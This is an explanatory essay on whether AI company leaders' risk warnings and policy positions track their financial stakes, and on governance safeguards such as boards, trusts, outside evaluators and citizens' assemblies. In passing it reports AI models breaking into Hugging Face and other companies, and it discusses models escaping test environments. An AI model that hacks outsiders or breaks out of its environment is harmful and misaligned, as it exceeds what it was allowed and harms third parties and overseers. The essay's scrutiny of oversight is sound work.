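| Sam Altman | 2015: AI will probably lead to "the end of the world". 2025: the arrival of superintelligence will feel "manageable". 2026: a 10% extinction risk this decade is unacceptable | 2023: for federal licensing. 2025: required government approval would be "disastrous". 2026: OpenAI backs a slowdown |
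| Dario Amodei | 2023: 10–25% chance of catastrophe. 2025: 25% | 2025: against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. 2026: for a legal speed limit |
| Elon Musk | 2014: humanity's "biggest existential threat". 2024: 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | 2014: for regulatory oversight. 2024: for California's safety bill. 2026: backs a slowdown |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. 2024: deception by AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk | 2024: Meta opposes California's safety bill |
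| Jensen Huang | 2023: has never worried about the technology | 2025: against controls on chip exports to China. 2026: against a slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2023: signs a statement calling extinction risk a global priority. 2025: AI could be "terribly destructive" | 2023: for a coordinated international response. 2026: Google DeepMind backs a slowdown |

Up to 2025, Altman's record fits the interest explanation best. In May 2023, when OpenAI was worth roughly $29 billion, he asked the Senate to license the most capable models and require outside audits. By May 2025 the company was worth $300 billion, and he told senators that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His warnings also softened. In early 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", but that November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay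 he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction.

Altman had other reasons to change his mind. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years without causing a catastrophe, a president hostile to regulation had taken office, and DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese developers were behind American ones. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so the company's value is a better measure of his power and reputation than of his wealth.

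Altman's next statements are harder to explain by self-interest. By September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman had more to protect than ever, but he sounded more worried than he had in years. The obvious cause is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out two months earlier. A cynic could reply that a company needs to look concerned after such an incident.

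Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI didn't fall as Anthropic became more valuable. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023, when investors valued the company at around $4 billion, and at 25% in September 2025, when they valued it at $183 billion. He did emphasize the benefits of AI more for a while, publishing a long essay in October 2024 about how good life with it could be, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". His position on policy changed much more than his estimate of the risk. In January 2026 he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. Eight months later, after Anthropic's own research had begun to speed up, he asked the whole industry to slow down.

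Musk's warnings have been steady too, but he has seldom limited his own work because of them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI to develop such models. Zuckerberg, Huang and Hassabis have each kept roughly to his own position for as long as he has been asked about it. Of the six, only Altman clearly played down the danger as his stake grew, and he later reversed himself. The leaders differ from one another much more than any one of them has changed.

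### Why specialised companies warn and Big Tech doesn't

Lovely found that the heads of the three leading specialised AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all said that AI could cause human extinction, while most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Tim Cook of Apple ignored a direct question about extinction. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to call AI an existential risk.

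Commercial interests could produce this pattern, since Microsoft and Meta had large, profitable businesses that new rules might damage, while a young company had to persuade recruits and investors that its technology would change everything. A selection effect could also produce it, because people who already thought AI was momentous and dangerous founded the specialised AI companies, whereas Nadella and Cook rose through companies that sold software and phones.

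Google is a small test because it has both kinds of leader. Hassabis regularly talks about extreme risks, while Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Both gain from Google's success, so the company's interest can't explain why they differ. Hassabis founded DeepMind as a scientist preoccupied with machine intelligence, while Pichai rose at Google by working on products such as the Chrome browser.

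A leader's motive for speaking, or for wanting others to keep quiet, is sometimes unusually plain. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and asked him to stop alarming people about AI. Metz reports that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He may also have believed the danger was imaginary.

### Who would pay for the rules

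Leaders' interests explain their positions on regulation better than their risk estimates. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would all have had to comply, opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill against his immediate interest, since it would have covered xAI. But he was also behind his rivals and at odds with OpenAI, so he may have had other interests in supporting it.

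Amodei and Huang have each taken the side on chip exports that suits their company. Controls on sales to China deprive Nvidia of customers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors of computing power. When Amodei argued for the controls in 2025, Huang publicly rebuked him, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts. Amodei has pointed out, however, that his position caused trouble with suppliers Anthropic depends on.

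When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported him but Huang did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A joint slowdown hurts a developer much less than slowing down alone, because it doesn't fall behind its rivals. It may even suit whichever company is ahead. But a chip supplier like Huang's Nvidia sells less if all its customers slow down together.

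On 29 September, the leaders of six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

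Huang has said he never worries about AI, and Amodei thinks there is a one in four chance of disaster. Both signed the accord, so a signature is almost no evidence of what the signatory believes. Comments about the accord are slightly better evidence. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

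### Political spending

The companies have also paid to influence the rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees with similar aims. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

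Each company's spending was consistent with what it had asked for in public, so none seems to have secretly funded the opposite policy. The spending is also consistent with companies acting in their own interests, except perhaps in Anthropic's case. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have joined the larger campaign or let others fund it.

Donations to presidents are harder to interpret. Musk spent more than $250 million in the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump, who went on to oppose slowing AI down. That would have been a strange choice if Musk had ranked AI risk above every other issue, but he had many other reasons to support Trump. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave the same amount. Large companies often give to whoever wins, so these gifts don't help distinguish the leaders who are worried about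 AI from those who aren't.

### Warnings as marketing, or as a way to keep out rivals

Some critics think the warnings themselves serve the companies. After Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the people who control a technology have historically been more dangerous than the technology. They argued that the rules these leaders proposed would strengthen their own power. They added that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

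That inference is too quick, because someone can believe in a danger and still go ahead, especially if he expects a rival to do so anyway, as Grace's example of the chief executive showed. Lazar and colleagues themselves thought that most signatories expected the danger to come later, and a person who holds that view has no reason to shut down today.

The claim about keeping out rivals rests on the fact that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a rule costs every company $50 million a year, it takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales and all the revenue of one with $50 million. Rules that cover only the most capable models spare small companies this cost, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks they create a different problem. When Amodei proposed new legislation in November 2026, Le Pogam objected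 that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also criticized Amodei for writing pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

Others see the warnings as advertising. Quartz wrote that one of Amodei's essays about the dangers of AI was also "a positioning statement". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse him of exaggerating risks to boost his company. Amodei answered that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of what he said. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of whether the company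 is sincere, because lawyers fill a prospectus with warnings to make it harder for shareholders to sue over those risks.

Lovely's comparison is the best reply to the broadest version of the charge, that fear of extinction is good for technology companies in general. If it were, more of their leaders would spread it, and Zuckerberg probably wouldn't have asked Musk to stop. The comparison is a weaker reply to the narrower charge that the fear helped a few young companies raise money and recruit staff. Lovely thought that OpenAI might have benefited from it. But Altman and Musk were warning about AI before they had an AI company to promote, and an employee at one of the leading developers, who had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant, told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine.

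The details of what a leader asks for are also evidence about motive. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would ask for immunity from lawsuits in return for following the rules. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that federal rules should leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

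Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with Congress that was closer to its commercial interest than what its chief executive, Amodei, later proposed in public. The draft, which leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin also complained that the draft made it extremely hard for the government to block a company's model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The company may have been offering a compromise that it thought Congress would pass.

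### Caution that costs money

Amodei answered Calvin by listing things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and bad for business. It had held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it improved its defences against hacking, and had probably lost much of its several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons had blocked so many harmless questions that biologists joked about the filters and competitors used them as a selling point. It had refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had also defied the Defense Department, which then sanctioned it.

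On 30 November Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, though Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

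The company also made itself wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, while Amodei asked Congress to make everyone, including its rivals, wait 60 to 90 days, about five times as long. One would expect this from someone who takes the danger seriously but doesn't want to lose the race, and also from someone who wants to look responsible without giving up much.

OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in September, when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A chief executive who cared only about revenue would probably have released it, although a model that misbehaved after release could also have cost the company money. The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before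 the company's models began hacking outsiders. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

All these acts were public, and a company can recover some of the cost of caution when the public sees it. Amodei is open about this. He has told new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, because rivals then tend to copy those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works as he describes, safety helps Anthropic hire, which is good for business. The November delay did not obviously hurt shareholders either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced it, though the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and might have risen for other reasons.

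Private caution is better evidence of sincerity than public caution, because it brings no praise. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided not to release it because he was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, and few outsiders knew at the time that the model existed. Self-interest explains this decision less well than anything else in the six leaders' records.

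Anthropic was then worth far less than it is now, and it has since loosened several of its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its next level of safeguards before releasing a model that needed the current one. In May 2025 it released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without meeting the original terms, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the 2023 version was out of date. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 version as a plan of action and "not a set of commitments". Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Calvin pointed out that they also removed the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control.

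So Anthropic has kept making expensive decisions in favour of safety, but as its stake has grown it has made fewer binding promises about future decisions. A promise made in advance is useful because the person who makes it has less at stake than he will later. A leader who expects to judge well when the time comes might see nothing wrong with making fewer of them, but the debaters and negotiators in the experiments on motivated reasoning also trusted their own judgement.

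### Taxes on AI fortunes

Several AI leaders have called for policies that would cost them part of their wealth. Amodei argued in January 2026 for higher taxes on AI fortunes, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour and on the returns from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

Amodei's argument openly appealed to self-interest. He told other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a tax, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". A rich person who expects angry voters to take half his fortune gains by offering a fifth instead. The proposals also carried little financial risk, because Congress was unlikely to adopt them soon. Giving money away is better evidence of sincerity, and the Anthropic founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

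Other billionaires preferred remedies that wouldn't raise their own taxes. Bezos suggested that the poorer half of earners should pay no federal income tax, and said that doubling his taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens. Musk wanted the federal government to send everyone large cheques. The differences between the leaders' positions on tax, unlike those on extinction, have little to do with how much each could lose, since all of them could lose billions.

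### METR's look inside Anthropic

Statements can be compared with the truth only when an outsider has seen the evidence behind them. In 2026 METR saw some of Anthropic's.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was "less confident" of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The company was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid saying that it had reached the threshold.

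METR then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

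METR had similar reservations about other claims. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic was probably right that the risk from its models acting against people's wishes was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But they judged the company's evidence far too weak to rule out the danger. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the February report didn't adequately support its reassuring conclusion.

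In all three reviews, Anthropic had been more reassuring than its evidence justified, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes err towards caution. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, particularly in the August case, where the true figure was so near the threshold that a small bias could decide the answer. But people with no commercial stake also underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so at least some of Anthropic's error was probably ordinary surprise.

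The check has limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, and the first is plainly a commercial interest. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

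The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) questioned METR's independence on other grounds. METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Amodei's, and several of its staff have ties to effective altruism, as do people at Anthropic. METR has contradicted Anthropic three times, which suggests that these ties did not make it lenient. The ties could still have given both organisations the same blind spots, or made them equally quick to be alarmed.

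### What Exxon knew and what it said

METR's findings raise the question of whether a financial stake distorts what people inside a company believe or only what the company tells outsiders. The best-documented case is the oil company Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of independent scientists.

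Exxon had a strong motive for wishful thinking about climate change, but its scientists still got the science right. The distortion came later, when its executives spent years telling the public that climate models were too uncertain to act on.

If AI companies behaved in the same way, a leader's public reassurances would be poor evidence that he was unworried, and his researchers might know more about the risks than he or they said publicly. There are hints of this. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed it only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic told Congress that similar incidents involving Claude were best explained by a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later withdrew from that position.

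The comparison with Exxon fails in some respects. Exxon's scientists were predicting a physical process they understood fairly well, while nobody has a tested method for forecasting extinction from AI, so AI companies have no accurate internal estimate to hide. Several AI leaders have also publicised the danger of their product, whereas Exxon minimised the danger of its own. Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion within months, but researchers had to wait decades for Exxon's documents.

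### What six people can and cannot show

The six records show that a growing stake does not always make leaders play down the danger. Amodei's estimate did not fall while the value of his company rose more than fortyfold. Leaders also do not always act on what they say. Musk called for a pause and started an AI company in the same month.

Six records can't establish how strongly interest usually influences leaders. If it had no influence, and each leader had an even chance of behaving as the interest explanation predicts, at least five of the six would still do so 11% of the time. The real chance is higher because the leaders aren't independent. They react to the same incidents, presidents and competitors, and sometimes to one another. Lovely and the Future of Life Institute were also looking for remarks about extreme risk, so they would have missed most of what a leader said when he was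 thinking about something else.

The main difficulty, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that nobody knows what these men would have said without their companies. Huang may offer the best evidence, because he has left Nvidia but kept his shares. If he now starts to express worry about AI in public, his job was probably holding him back. If he keeps comparing it to a microwave oven, as he did in 2023, then either the shares are enough to keep him optimistic or he has believed it all along.

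## Safeguards proposed against the influence of wealth and power

Safeguards are rules or institutions meant to limit the effect of a decision-maker's wealth or power on decisions. One of the many proposed is the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their equity, though they will keep their votes. Huang did almost the opposite, giving up his authority over Nvidia but keeping his shares. A safeguard only helps if it addresses the specific way wealth or power distorts a person's decisions. For example, taking away a founder's money won't make him less overconfident, and an outside audit won't change what he wants.

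### Limiting what leaders can gain

A leader who would earn less from a risky decision has less reason to persuade himself that it is safe. The Anthropic pledges reduce only this financial stake. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the founders' votes don't depend on how much stock they own, so they could give away all their stock and still control the company. A founder who mainly wants control or a place in history loses little by keeping the pledge.

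The pledge may not encourage caution even in a founder who wants money only to spend. The rich person on Jones's logarithmic curve would accept a 15% risk of death to become ten times richer. If she gives away 80% of her fortune, success still multiplies the rest by ten, and she would accept a 17% risk because she has less to lose. If she instead promised to give away 80% of any increase in her fortune, success would make her only 2.8 times richer, and she would accept at most a 7% risk. Giving up future gains should therefore restrain a leader more than giving up a fixed share of everything.

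From 2019, OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A cap that high has no effect until a company is extremely successful. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in 2025, when the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues made a broader proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a contract, long before it became enormously profitable, to donate part of any profits that were large relative to the world economy. In one illustration, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with $3 trillion in annual profit would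 owe about $370 billion.

Companies might agree to such a clause early because they would probably never have to pay. But the company in the example would keep 88% of its profits, so its owners would have almost as much reason to gamble as before. The clause would do more to share the benefits of AI than to improve anyone's judgement. No frontier AI company appears to have signed one. A company with $3 trillion in annual profits could also afford a long legal fight to escape the clause.

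Taxes don't require the owner's consent, although several AI leaders say they would welcome them. In 2026 Californian unions said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, according to Axios. Such a tax would take about $1 billion from someone with $20 billion but nothing from what the next model earned. A high tax on gains would do more to change a leader's decisions, though it would also give owners more reason to move away or lobby against it.

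Anthropic also committed 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Together with the founders' pledges and the matching of employees' donations, this would devote about a fifth of the company to public purposes. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* noted that Anthropic had not yet explained who would choose the recipients.

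The fund could spread the bias it is meant to offset. Charities and research groups that hoped for a grant would want Anthropic's share price to rise, and might hesitate to criticise the company. Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead. That would avoid favouritism, but it would give ordinary people a small financial interest in fast AI progress, which their caution might otherwise help to slow.

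### Overseers who can replace the board

Anthropic's main safeguard against the influence of power is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies this arrangement as a response to externalities, meaning harms that the company's technology might cause to members of the public, who can't negotiate with the company as customers and workers can. The trust is meant to make directors answer to someone who considers the public's interests.

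The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can elect directors who would. Anthropic's board, which the trustees are supposed to supervise, chose the first trustees, who then gained the right to choose their successors. The trust has even weakened one ordinary check on the founders. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL.

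The founders' single share carries 50.1% of most other votes, including those for the remaining directors. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders keep their special voting power until the number of them in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have passed. Some of the founders are in their thirties, so they could keep this power for decades.

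A large enough majority of stockholders can also change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay from before the company went public, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) see the stockholders' override as an advantage. They warn that overseers who answer to nobody may overreach, though they accept that overseers may also do too little.

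Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had wanted to prevent.

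Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors made the same mistake when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Those directors formally had more power than Anthropic's trustees, because no investor could remove them. But more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back. Two of the three outside directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had left the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

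Some of them might have left anyway. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling superintelligence, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. But many of the employees who forced Altman's return owned valuable stakes in OpenAI that would have lost their worth if the company collapsed, so a financial interest helped defeat a safeguard against power. Anthropic's employees also own shares and could side with the founders for the same reason.

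OpenAI restructured in October 2025 but left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The foundation's safety committee can block decisions about safety and security. The table compares this arrangement with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it chooses | A majority | All of them |
| Its financial stake | Trustees may not directly hold stock | Owns 26% of the company |
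| Can investors remove it? | Yes, with a large enough majority | No |

The foundation that oversees OpenAI is stronger but less independent. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, the foundation's stake would be worth about $360 billion. The directors don't own that money, but stopping an important model would shrink the charity they run. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried also said that Altman had selected the current board and that it was unlikely to do anything drastic soon.

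More fundamentally, the two arrangements cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody holds comparable power over Musk at SpaceX or Zuckerberg at Meta. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such overseers to take any profitable opportunity that either one gives up for safety.

### Checking what leaders believe

A careful leader may still misjudge the danger. Outside evaluators can help with that if they see the company's internal data and have no stake in the answer. METR's reviews, which found that Anthropic had been more reassuring than its evidence justified, are the best evidence that such checks can work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR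 later published a detailed report. But the company decides what evaluators see and for how long, and evaluators also need employees who will talk to them freely.

OpenAI put that freedom in doubt around the beginning of October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. He said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material,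 according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still arranging for outside assessors to work inside the company, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not publish details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

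Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, particularly ones that would help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI's account is true, employees will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi treats clear rules as an early test of whether the company means what it says.

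The law only partly protects employees who report AI dangers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, forbids companies from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Employees can also lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. A strong safeguard would therefore protect employees' shares as well as their jobs.

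Anonymous surveys would make it safer for employees to contradict their leaders. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. A regular survey might have revealed this gap before the accident. An outside body could ask everyone at an AI company how likely the next model is to cause serious harm, and publish the answers by rank. The survey would be less useful if most of the staff owned shares, because they might have the same bias as their leaders.

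Leaders could also publish forecasts that others can score, such as the chance that one of the company's models will break out of a test environment within six months. Nobody can usefully score an estimate of extinction risk, since survival would be only weak evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 20%. The usual score for a forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If a breakout happened, a leader who had given it a 10% chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it 40% would score 0.36.

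These scores would reveal extreme overconfidence quickly but take years to reveal a moderate bias. If a leader gave a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance was 15%, about 15 would happen instead of the predicted 10. But even if 10% were the true chance, 15 or more would happen about 7% of the time. Leaders might also choose easy questions, so someone else should write them.

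### Letting the public decide

A citizens' assembly removes selection effects more directly than any reform inside a company. Organisers choose members by lot, usually matching the population's age, sex and education, so being ambitious or unusually hopeful about AI doesn't help anyone get a seat. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. If 60% of the public would refuse a particular risk, a majority of 100 people chosen at random would refuse it about 97% of the time. In practice an assembly is less representative than a random sample, because people can decline the invitation.

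AI companies have tried simpler kinds of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's ideas. About half the ideas in the resulting rules matched Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic was free to ignore the result. It kept its own rules for its commercial models, but in 2024 added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

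OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It compared the opinions of about 1,000 people in several countries with its own rules for how models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to adopt.

Governments can act on such discussions more forcefully. Moreira and colleagues mention a national deliberation on forged media, held in Taiwan in 2024 on an online platform from Stanford University. About 450 people took part, and a few months later the legislature passed a law that can make online platforms pay for losses from fraudulent advertisements. But politicians can ignore the results. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without a filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. At their last meeting, the assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

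None of the AI exercises covered whether a company should train its next model or how much danger people would accept. They show that ordinary people can write sensible rules for a chatbot, which is much easier than answering those questions. To give an assembly real power over training, a company would have to write that power into its charter, or a legislature would have to require it.

Critics object that handing such decisions to the public would disregard expertise. The public has so far expected slower progress than experts have, and slower than actually occurred, so an assembly might see no need for a precaution until it was too late. It might also ban something harmless because it sounded frightening. Moreira and colleagues also warn that a majority may impose its interests on a minority. For example, a healthy majority could vote for a long delay while people with fatal diseases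 were hoping for a cure.

One proposal is for the public to decide how much risk is acceptable while experts estimate how much there is. Knowing how a model works doesn't entitle an engineer to decide what risk other people should run. British safety regulators already separate the two questions. They generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for people living near a hazardous plant, and engineers then calculate whether the plant meets that limit. The regulators published the limits for nuclear power stations after a public inquiry asked them to, and invited the public to comment.

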